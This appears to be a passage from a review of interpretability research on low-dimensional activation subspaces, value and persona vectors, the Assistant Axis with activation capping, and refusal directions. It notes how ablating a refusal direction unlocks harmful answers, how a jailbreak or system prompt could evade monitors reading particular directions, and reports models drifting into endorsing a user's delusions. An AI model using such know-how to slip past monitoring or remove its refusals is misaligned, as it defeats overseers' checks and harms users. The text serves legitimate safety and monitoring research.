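In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger subspace. Their main task was a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description, such as "dried grape", and has to produce the matching word, "raisin". Up to 48 examples come before the query. The words came from a set of 1,854 everyday objects.

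Xu and colleagues chose the subspace without looking at the model's outputs. They recorded last-token activations for many descriptions and searched for patterns that a linear projection could recover from every layer in the second half of the network. They then shuffled the descriptions separately for each layer, which destroys any real correspondence between layers, and kept only the patterns that matched across layers better than 95% of the shuffled versions. This left about 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B and about 1,245 of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

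The count is high partly because the subspace represents which object the model has in mind, and there are many objects. Every prompt in the main experiment sets the same task. The subspace therefore can't show how many dimensions a model needs to tell one task from another, but it does show how information from the examples reaches the answer. Xu and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1 70B in four ways:

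- To restore performance, they corrupted part of the prompt and patched the subspace from a clean run. With 24 examples, this recovered up to 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word when they had corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 88% when they had corrupted the answers, and 98% when they had corrupted the query.
- Ablating the subspace lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which divides the probability by more than 2.7. Performance did not collapse, and the effect shrank as the number of examples grew.
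- Keeping only the subspace and deleting everything else left performance almost unchanged at most layers, except near the end of the network.
- To test transfer, they took the difference between two objects' activations under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace found under another set, and added it there.

The transfer test is the most relevant to stability. It takes the difference between, for example, "raisin" and "crepe" under one set of examples and adds it to the activation for "crepe" under a different set, which should make the model answer "raisin". At the best layer, the average shift in log-probability between such pairs was 17.13, which multiplies the odds by roughly 27 million. This was close to the effect of patching within a single context. Xu and colleagues fitted a rotation between the two contexts on some objects and tested it on others, so the arrangement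 of objects carries over from one set of examples to another. The test doesn't show that a fixed readout would work in both contexts, because the rotation corrects for any difference in orientation. The subspaces overlapped more as the number of examples rose to 24.

Restoration improved steadily as Xu and colleagues increased the subspace from 64 to 2,048 dimensions, so 1,180 isn't a sharp boundary. At 2,048, the subspace was less consistent from one set of examples to another. They found the same general pattern on antonyms and on three tasks about places. Ablating all 1,180 dimensions would weaken the ability without removing it, which suggests that the model can also use information outside them.

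Their control was again a random subspace of equal dimension, and how strict a test this is depends on the model. In Llama-3.1 70B, the subspace had 1,180 dimensions, and a random one of that size holds about 14% of a random vector's squared length. In Qwen2.5 3B, it had 1,537 dimensions out of 2,048, so a random one holds 75%. Random subspaces often did as well as the chosen one in that model, or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that small models rely on more diffuse representations. That may be true, but patching three-quarters of an activation would probably restore much of the behaviour wherever the information was.

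### Ten dimensions for images

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, found a much smaller shared subspace in models that take both images and text. They showed Ministral 3 (3B) nine images from three classes, each with a nonsense label ("Rud", "Baz" or "Gip"), and asked for the label of a tenth. The classes came from ten datasets, which included satellite photographs, textures, aircraft and flowers. Since the labels mean nothing, the model has to learn them from the examples.

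A linear map was trained to reduce the 3,072 activation values at the token just before each label to 128. It was trained to place a new image close to the average of its own class and at right angles to the averages of the others, while the model's weights stayed fixed. At layer 16, picking the class with the closest average gave about 90% accuracy, compared with the model's own 82.4%. The map's participation ratio was about 10.

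This participation ratio measures how evenly the trained map weights its directions, whereas the usual one measures how activations vary. Weight decay during training shrinks directions that the task doesn't need, which lowers the ratio. The ratio changed little with the number of classes and examples, and depended more on the images. A similar map for the image tokens, one layer earlier, had a participation ratio of 9.7 when de Senneville and colleagues trained it on all ten datasets or on textures alone, and 6.6 when they trained it on aircraft alone. Maps trained on a single dataset also did best on their own kind of image, so the geometry is only partly shared.

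Ablating the top 15 directions at every token lowered the model's accuracy by 12.9 points, from 82.4% to 69.5%. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, so the model kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. Ablating 128 random directions lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and ablating all 128 directions of the map lowered it no more than ablating the top 15. When de Senneville and colleagues ablated the 15 directions only at the token that predicts the label, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. They suggest that later layers copy the missing information back from other tokens. An intervention at a single token can therefore fail even when it targets the right directions.

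Two results show that the ablation did more than cause general damage. Doubling the activation's component along the 15 directions raised accuracy by 3.9 points, which damage couldn't do. De Senneville and colleagues also ablated the full 128-dimensional subspace on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 4 to 17 points on three classification tasks, but rose by 3 to 6.5 points on three of four tasks that asked whether two items matched. In matching tasks the answer doesn't depend on how closely the query resembles the earlier examples, so information about that resemblance can mislead the model.

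The ten dimensions represent the images more than the rule the prompt teaches. When de Senneville and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the map's accuracy was almost the same up to layer 16, so the model builds this representation without using the labels. It must connect image classes to "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip" later. A monitor on these directions could detect which images the model treats as similar, but not which label it has learned to give them.

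### Patches that create a pathway

All of these experiments face the objection that Makelov, Lange and Nanda raise in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*: a patch can create a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. A tiny network shows how. It copies its input x into two hidden numbers, H1 and H3, and leaves a third, H2, at zero. Its output is

0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3

In every ordinary run, the output equals the input and comes entirely through H3. The hidden activation is (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), so the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output by using a difference in H1, which has no effect on the output, to activate H2, which is zero in every ordinary run. The result could be mistaken for evidence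 that the network stores its input along this direction.

The usual controls don't reveal the mistake. Patching everything except this direction leaves the output at 1. Ablating the direction in the first run gives 0, and keeping only that direction gives 1. Patching, ablating and isolating H3, the number the network really uses, give the same results. In a network this simple, patching the complement must fail whenever patching the subspace succeeds, because the two effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Comparing against a random subspace doesn't help either, since it would do worse than both the genuine direction and the misleading one.

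The risk is greatest inside multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. They expand an activation into a longer list of numbers, usually about four times as long, and then compress it again. The compression discards most directions in the longer list, so many directions vary between prompts without affecting the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem. For MLP layers, they propose keeping only the part of the direction that survives the compression and checking whether the patch still works.

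Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects sound explanations. In the tiny network, applying the check to H3 leaves a shortened direction that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. However, the misleading direction, shortened the same way, moves the output to 2.6, and both directions give 5 when rescaled to full length. The network is too simple to show whether the check works in general, but it does show that failing the check doesn't prove a pathway is false.

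Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from a real model. GPT-2 had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gave something to. The right next word is "Mary". Makelov, Lange and Nanda used an automated search to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Wu and colleagues point out that patching such directions produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model normally gets 91.6% right, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had measured how far the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

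The method researchers use to choose a subspace is a better safeguard than the controls they run afterwards. The search in GPT-2 selected the direction that made the patch most effective, and such a search will include a dormant direction like H2 if that improves the patch. Choosing directions by how activations ordinarily vary gives H2 no weight, because H2 never varies.

By this standard, the objection doesn't apply to Hendel and colleagues, who copied a whole activation that the model had produced itself. Xu and colleagues chose their subspace by matching activations across layers, and de Senneville and colleagues trained theirs to separate images. Neither group chose directions for their effect on the model's output. Tang and colleagues used the output vectors of the correct answers, but only through their covariation with ordinary activations, and a direction that hardly varies adds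 little to that covariation. They also patched the residual stream. Their tests with random and unrelated subspaces don't address the objection, and neither does the failure of patching the complement. A more direct test would check whether the patched activations resemble ones that the model produces without patching, since a patched activation combines 73 coordinates from one run with 4,023 from another.

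## Experiments on values and personas set by a system prompt

When a system prompt tells a model to value tradition or act as a jester, there is no single correct answer, so researchers can't test whether an activation patch restores it. They have instead collected thousands of replies, averaged their activations and studied the differences between the averages. These differences show what replies expressing the same value or character have in common, but they reveal less about any individual reply, which is what a monitor would have to judge.

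### Two vectors for each value

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether a model uses the same directions to express a value when a system prompt asks for it and when nothing does. They call these prompted and intrinsic expression. Their values were the ten in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as power, benevolence, tradition and achievement. They built the vectors in three steps:

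1. They gave the model 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt that named a value and defined it.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, labelled each reply by whether it expressed the value. In a check on 300 items, its agreement with human annotators was 91.5%.
3. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each reply. The value vector is the average over the replies that expressed the value minus the average over those that didn't.

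Doing the third step separately for each kind of system prompt gives a prompted vector and an intrinsic vector for every value. The prompted vector is the difference between replies that expressed the value specified in the prompt and replies that did not. Both sets of replies had the system prompt, so the vector does not isolate the effect of adding one. It probably reflects following instructions as well as the value itself.

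The replies on the two sides can also answer different questions. In one example for the value of achievement, the reply that expressed the value gave advice on getting a higher salary, and the one that didn't explained how to stop measuring one's worth by productivity. So the vectors probably partly reflect the subject of the conversation.

The two vectors for a value point in similar but not identical directions. To test what each can do without the other, Han and colleagues subtract from one vector its projection onto the other:

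v_int − (v_int·v_prompt / v_prompt·v_prompt) v_prompt

This leaves the part of the intrinsic vector that is orthogonal to the prompted vector. Swapping the two vectors gives the part of the prompted vector that is orthogonal to the intrinsic one.

They also use singular value decomposition to describe each pair with two axes in the plane that contains both vectors. The shared axis is the direction that maximises the sum of the two vectors' squared projections, and the unique axis is perpendicular to it. If the vectors are equally long, the shared axis runs halfway between them and the unique axis is parallel to their difference. If they are also 60° apart, the shared axis holds 75% of each vector's squared length. The other 25% lies along the unique axis, where the two vectors' components point in opposite directions.

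Any two vectors less than 90° apart have a shared axis of this kind, so finding one doesn't show that it represents the value. The arrangement of the ten shared axes is better evidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components explain 72.5% of the variance among them, whereas ten unrelated directions of equal length would give about 22%. Schwartz's theory places the values around a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the shared axes to fit that circle. For four broad groups of values, the fit had an R² of 0.71, against 0.56 for random directions. For the ten individual values, R² was only 0.29 against 0.23 in Qwen, and 0.25 against 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B. The axes reflect the broad groups in Qwen, but there is little evidence that they reflect the order of individual values.

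### Steering with each part

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Han and colleagues multiplied a value vector by four and added it to Qwen2.5-7B's activations at one layer. They chose this strength so that the model lost fewer than five points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They then gave the model the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with different priorities and asks respondents how similar they are to each. The model answered once on a fixed six-point scale and once in its own words, and another model scored the free-form answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the average change over ten values and five languages.

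| Vector added | Fixed scale | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, with the prompted part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, with the intrinsic part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

After the component shared by the two vectors was removed, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the fixed scale, while the intrinsic vector kept only 27%. Han and colleagues conclude that prompting adds information that the intrinsic vector lacks. But when the model answered in its own words, each vector kept about half of its effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, what remained of the prompted vector had the stronger effect in both formats, so the size of the asymmetry depends on the model and the answer format.

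The vectors also affected behaviour outside questionnaires. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores unethical choices, steering with the prompted power vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking score by 11.3%, while steering with the prompted benevolence vector lowered it by 3.1%.

Replies steered with the intrinsic remainder had more varied wording, with 40% of their two-word sequences distinct, compared with 20% for the prompted remainder. The prompted vectors made a narrow set of words more likely, such as "success" for achievement and "safety" for security. To check whether this came from the wording of the system prompts, Han and colleagues wrote new prompts that described the behaviour without naming the value. The vocabulary widened slightly but remained much narrower than with intrinsic vectors. A detector fitted to prompted replies might therefore rely partly on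 these words.

### A direction common to all ten values

For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.476. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would give roughly 0. The mean direction of the differences accounted for 48% to 68% of the variance across them. Since values such as power and benevolence have little in common, Han and colleagues propose that this direction represents compliance with the system prompt.

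Han and colleagues tested the idea on tasks unrelated to the ten values. When a system prompt urged a model to answer harmful requests, steering along the common direction made it do so much more often. The steering could strengthen instruction-following or weaken refusal, and they suggest that it may work partly by weakening refusal.

Harmless instructions separate these explanations better, and the results on them are mixed. In one test, the models had to translate a sentence into Spanish or French so that a person in it was grammatically male or female, as instructed. Steering at the highest strength raised accuracy from 40% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 46% to 52% in Llama-3.1-8B. The other test, IFEval, uses requirements that a program can check, such as including a keyword or writing in a given format. Steering at the same strength raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 28.5% to 30.4%, but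 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 30.3% to 14.6% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 20.9% to 9.6%.

Han and colleagues conclude that the direction changes how models use abilities they already have and doesn't add new ones. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why steering halved Llama's accuracy. There is stronger evidence that the direction makes a model give up its default behaviour when a prompt pushes against it than that it improves instruction-following in general.

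### What a monitor on the shared axis would miss

A developer who wants to detect a value might monitor the shared axis, which prompted and intrinsic expressions of the value have in common. The developer could not tell from this monitor whether a system prompt was responsible. Two vectors of equal length have the same projection onto the axis halfway between them, so a prompted preference for power and an intrinsic one would give the same reading.

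It would also underestimate some prompted behaviour. The prompted remainder still shifts the model's answers, but it is at right angles to the intrinsic vector and so lies partly off the shared axis. If the intrinsic and full prompted vectors are equally long and 60° apart, adding the remainder moves the reading half as far as adding the full prompted vector does. Yet on the fixed-scale questionnaire, the remainder had almost three-quarters of the full vector's effect.

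The most serious gap is that monitoring the shared axes could miss changes along the common compliance direction. This direction is an average of the differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors, and when the vectors are equally long, those differences are perpendicular to the shared axes. A system prompt could therefore make the model much more willing to follow harmful instructions while barely changing the reading for each value.

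Han and colleagues suggest using the prompted-only directions to detect attempts to exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. This detector would cover part of this gap, but it might also respond whenever a model obeys an ordinary system prompt. Most system prompts are harmless, and developers want models to follow them.

The best direction for detecting a value also differs from the best one for changing it. Han and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish replies that expressed a value from those that didn't. The probes reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of about 0.95 out of 1. But steering Qwen2.5-7B along the probes' directions raised prompted values by 1.87 points on the questionnaire, while steering along the differences of means raised them by 2.84.

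### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues applied similar methods to characters. They drew up their list of 275 roles with the help of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each role. Combining the five prompts with the 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. They did this with three chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

A judge model sorted the replies into those that fully played the role, those that partly played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that didn't play it. Lu and colleagues kept the first two groups separate and discarded any group with fewer than ten replies. For each group they kept, they averaged the model's middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the replies to get a vector. A role such as "robot" could produce two vectors, "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They then ran PCA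 on these vectors, and repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, such as "methodical" and "flippant".

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance between roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance between traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

These counts are small for hundreds of vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions. But Lu and colleagues don't compare them with the count for the same number of unrelated prompts, so some of the compactness could be a general property of the layer.

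Lu and colleagues also measured activations in 18,777 replies from ordinary chats. The persona components covered between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. This share is large for so few directions, since 19 random directions in Llama's 8,192-dimensional activation space would cover about 0.2% on average. Few of these chats are likely to have involved an assigned character, so something else, such as topic or format, probably also moves activations along the persona components. A monitor that treated all such movement as a change of character would raise false alarms.

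Another result suggests that the components depend heavily on the text. Lu and colleagues gave the chat model's replies to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. Lu and colleagues infer that models acquire these directions when they first learn to predict text. But the base model only read the replies, so it can represent a character when reading the character's words in much the same way as the chat model does when writing them. If so, a user who pastes in a pirate story might change a monitor's reading even though the model's own character hasn't changed.

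### The Assistant Axis

In all three models, the first component runs from characters such as the bohemian, the bard and the ghost to ones such as the engineer, the evaluator and the consultant. The model's average default reply lies almost at the consultant end, 3% of the way in from the edge of the range, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine components.

This led Lu and colleagues to define the Assistant Axis as the average activation over default replies minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in every model, so the two directions are less than 45° apart.

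Different models have different activation spaces, so Lu and colleagues couldn't compare the directions themselves and instead compared how the roles lined up along each component. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 with Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and almost zero with Gemma. The models received the same roles, prompts and questions, which may account for some of the agreement. However, in Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis from the difference of averages.

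Steering showed that the axis influences whether a model leaves its default persona, but the character it takes on depends on other things. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Gemma tended to invent non-human identities, and Llama invented human and non-human ones about equally often. Strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

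### Movement during conversations

Lu and colleagues then measured how models move along the axis in longer conversations. Three other models played the user, and each held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each chat model on each of four subjects. The activations stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and mostly stayed there in conversations about writing. They moved well away from it when the simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature and awareness. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift, but interpreting it as a change of persona assumes that the fixed axis keeps the same meaning throughout the conversation.

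Much of this movement seems to be a response to the user's latest message rather than a steady shift that accumulates, though each message also depends on what came before. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict where the next reply would lie on the axis. The predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while demands that it describe its experiences moved it away. A program that read only the user's messages could therefore predict much of what a monitor on the axis would measure.

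A model's position on the axis after its opening turn correlates moderately with how often it then gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues prompted the models with each of the 275 roles and ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns, and followed each one with 440 harmful questions. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, while the rate for models far from that end depended on the character.

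Individual conversations show how the reading can be useful. In one, a simulated user told Qwen that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness and their family was worried. The reading fell, and Qwen began to endorse the user's beliefs. In another, a user in distress grew attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind. As the reading fell, Llama began to encourage this and missed the signs of an emergency. Lu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often a low reading comes with replies like these.

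### Activation capping

To prevent such movement, Lu and colleagues used a method that they call activation capping. It changes an activation only if its position on the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 5 and the activation's position along v is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

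Lu and colleagues tried different thresholds and groups of layers in Qwen and Llama, and got the best results from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of each network. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in 912,000 earlier replies, which is about the average position of default replies. Capping probably changes many default replies too, since a large share of them should fall below that average.

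Capping was tested on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt meant to make the model adopt a character willing to answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Capping reduced the number of harmful answers by nearly 60%, which would still leave about a quarter to a third of the replies harmful.

Performance did not fall overall on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same prompts and benchmarks, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusions, and Llama suggested that the distressed user seek support from other people.

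Capping along the first principal component reduced harm less than capping along the axis, even though that component detected the same movement in conversations and had similar effects when used for ordinary steering. Two directions can therefore be about equally useful for monitoring but not for control. When a prompt made Qwen an information broker involved in insider trading, the model capped along the axis still took on the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The role must therefore have influenced its replies through something other than a low position on the axis.

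Anthropic presents the axis as a way to detect when a model starts to move towards another character, and capping as a way to stabilise the model. The experiments give some support for this in the three models, but these are smaller than the leading commercial models, and Lu and colleagues ran them without step-by-step reasoning. The users in the long conversations were simulated.

### From average characters to single replies

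*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, treats Lu and colleagues' result as a good sign that personas occupy a low-dimensional space. The result shows that the averages for these roles lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. But a monitor has to classify single replies, and averaging removes most of the differences between replies.

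The activation for one reply can be written as a sum of five parts:

reply = overall average + role + question + role-and-question + remainder

The role part is the same in all of a character's replies. The question part is the same for every character that answers a given question, so it largely cancels when Lu and colleagues compare roles that answered the same questions. The role-and-question part is whatever a character does differently from one question to the next. For example, a demon might be charming when asked about friendship and cruel when asked about revenge. These differences belong to the character, but they average out over 240 questions, as does the remainder, which includes chance differences in wording.

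Suppose the role part has a variance of 10, all within four directions, and replies within one role have a variance of 90, spread evenly over 500 directions. Averaging 1,200 independent replies per role reduces the 90 to 0.075. Four components then explain over 99% of the variance between the role averages, but only about 11% of the variance between single replies. PCA on the averages would give the same four dimensions even if most of the 90 came from a character's reactions to particular questions. With only ten replies per group, averaging would reduce the 90 to 9, so almost half of the variance between averages would be unrelated to the role's general character.

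The list of roles also limits what PCA can find. The number of vectors caps the number of dimensions, as in Gao and colleagues' theory, though the counts of 4 to 19 are far below that cap. A direction can appear only if the roles differ along it. A list with many ghosts, bards, analysts and reviewers will tend to produce a component that separates fantastical characters from professional ones. For example, if no two roles differ in their loyalty to a company, PCA can't reveal a direction for loyalty, however strongly a system prompt might change that loyalty. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete and likely misses some dimensions of persona.

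A longer list of personas helps with this limit but not with the effects of averaging. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses about 2,000 persona descriptions, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, and records the activation at the last token of each reply. It subtracts the activation for the same question under a neutral prompt, which removes much of the effect of the topic, and then averages the differences over 40 questions. It treats the results as points on a curved manifold and steers along the curve. If personas lie on a curved surface, counting linear components would overstate the number of variables needed to describe them, but averaging can make the count too low for single replies.

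Other researchers look for the directions that predict a persona instead of those with the most variance. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) trains a linear classifier to distinguish activations with a persona instruction, such as one to respond in Chinese, from activations without it. It then removes the classifier's direction from the activations, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. If classifiers still succeed after several rounds, a monitor based on the first direction alone misses usable information. The number of rounds can be misleading, however. A classifier with more dimensions than examples can usually separate the training data even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on new examples shows that a direction carries information about the persona.

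A persona signal can also be useful for monitoring when it accounts for little of the variance. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that comparing whole activations can miss persona differences that appear after projection onto a small subspace fitted to the task. The study used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found this effect only in some kinds of dialogue.

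Researchers could use the model replies from Lu and colleagues' study to test how many components a monitor needs to recognise a known character from a single reply. They could subtract the default reply's activation from the activation of each reply to the same question, without averaging the results, and train classifiers to identify the role from the top 4, 19, 100 or more components. They would then test the classifiers on new questions. Repeating the PCA without some of the roles would show whether the same components also separate characters that weren't used to find them.

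## How many directions it takes to steer a behaviour

PCA counts the directions along which activations vary, whether or not those directions affect the output. Researchers can instead count the directions they must change to switch a behaviour on or off. Most of this work is on refusal, because refusals are easy to detect. Steering works much better on refusals that come from training to avoid harm than on refusals that a prompt asks for.

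### One refusal direction or a cone of them

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction was enough to control refusal. They subtracted a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this vector to the model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. Ablating the vector at every layer and token made it answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

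In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent towards three goals: adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. The directions they found had fewer side effects than the difference of averages. Ablating the difference of averages lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7.

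They then looked for families of such directions, called cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions, as long as no weight is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction can induce refusal when added and suppress it when ablated.

A developer may not need to change all five directions to control refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 4, where a and b are an activation's positions along two perpendicular directions. A harmful request gives a = b = 3, and a harmless one gives zero for both. Ablating the first direction leaves a total of 3, so the model complies with the harmful request. Adding 5 along the first direction makes it refuse the harmless one. The second direction and every direction between the two work equally well. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though a single number, a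 + b, determines whether the model refuses.

The cone matters more for monitoring. In this example, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) could cancel b and make the model comply, while a monitor that read only a would still show 3. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that are independent in the strict sense that intervening on one leaves the model's use of the others unchanged. But their search selected directions for their effect on the output, so some may work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use, a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised about patching.

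### Refusing harm and refusing on command

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control over it. A behaviour is t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off, both when adding the directions and when ablating them. Control is measured as the share of replies that change as intended and remain coherent. If ablation succeeded on 50%, 70%, 90% and 90% of replies with one, two, three and five directions, and the success rate for adding also levelled off at three, the behaviour would be three-dimensionally steerable.

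Wang and colleagues tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built one set of subspaces for refusal that comes from safety training and another for refusal in general, each from 200 contrasting pairs:

- For safety refusal, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues had done.
- For general refusal, they contrasted a refusing reply with an agreeing reply to the same harmless question.

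They extracted directions from the differences in three ways: PCA, singular value decomposition (which here amounts to PCA without first subtracting the mean), and k-means clustering, which groups the differences and uses each group's average. With a single group, k-means gives the ordinary difference of averages.

They tested adding on 50 harmless questions, and ablation on 50 questions in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. The models gave three replies to each question.

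One direction was enough to control safety refusal in both Qwen and Llama. Adding more directions brought little improvement, and ablating a single direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when the prompt repeated the rule against them. All three extraction methods worked in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama, probably because it subtracts the mean difference, which is the direction Arditi and colleagues used.

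Ablating the safety directions had little effect, however, when the prompt ordered the model to refuse everything. Ablating directions derived from refusing and agreeing replies didn't work either. In Llama, the benefit of adding k-means directions levelled off at about three, and ablation failed in all four settings even with five. In Qwen, ablation affected refusal but made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that five dimensions don't capture refusal in general contexts, and that it must therefore have a richer geometry than safety refusal.

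### Why five directions may have failed

The experiment shows that those five directions don't control refusal on command, but five others, or even one other, might. Wang and colleagues built the subspaces for the two kinds of refusal differently, which may explain part of the gap.

The safety contrast uses the activation at the end of the request, before the model has replied, whereas the general contrast uses the activation at the end of a complete reply. That reply already contains the refusal, so the activation may reflect an apology in the text rather than whatever leads a model to refuse. If so, ablating directions found this way might not prevent a refusal. Wang and colleagues did not build a subspace by contrasting the same harmless question with and without the order to refuse everything, which would match their hardest test.

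The safety contrast has a different weakness, because harmful and harmless requests differ in more than whether the model refuses them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. They found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. If the safety direction partly represents harmfulness, ablating it should do little when the question is harmless and the refusal comes from an instruction. That would explain the result without a richer geometry.

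Wang and colleagues also ablated only the middle third of the layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated all of them. The instruction to refuse stays in the context, so later layers may be able to attend to it again and restore what the ablation removed.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by building directions for 11 kinds of refusal in the same way. Each direction came from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that didn't. Some refusals concerned safety, and others were responses to vague questions or to requests beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

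The effect of ablation did depend on the kind of refusal. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts that called for other kinds. Ablating a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly. So one direction can control refusals with different causes if it is built from examples that cover those causes. None of the 11 kinds was an order to refuse everything, so these results don't cover the hardest case in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

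Joad and colleagues describe the directions as geometrically distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma-2-9B. Unrelated prompts could give similar figures, because ten of the 11 directions subtract the same average over harmless prompts. If three averages are equally far apart, the differences from one of them to the other two form two sides of an equilateral triangle and have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The figures are therefore not a sign of partial overlap, and the steering results are better evidence that the kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

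### Side effects on other kinds of refusal

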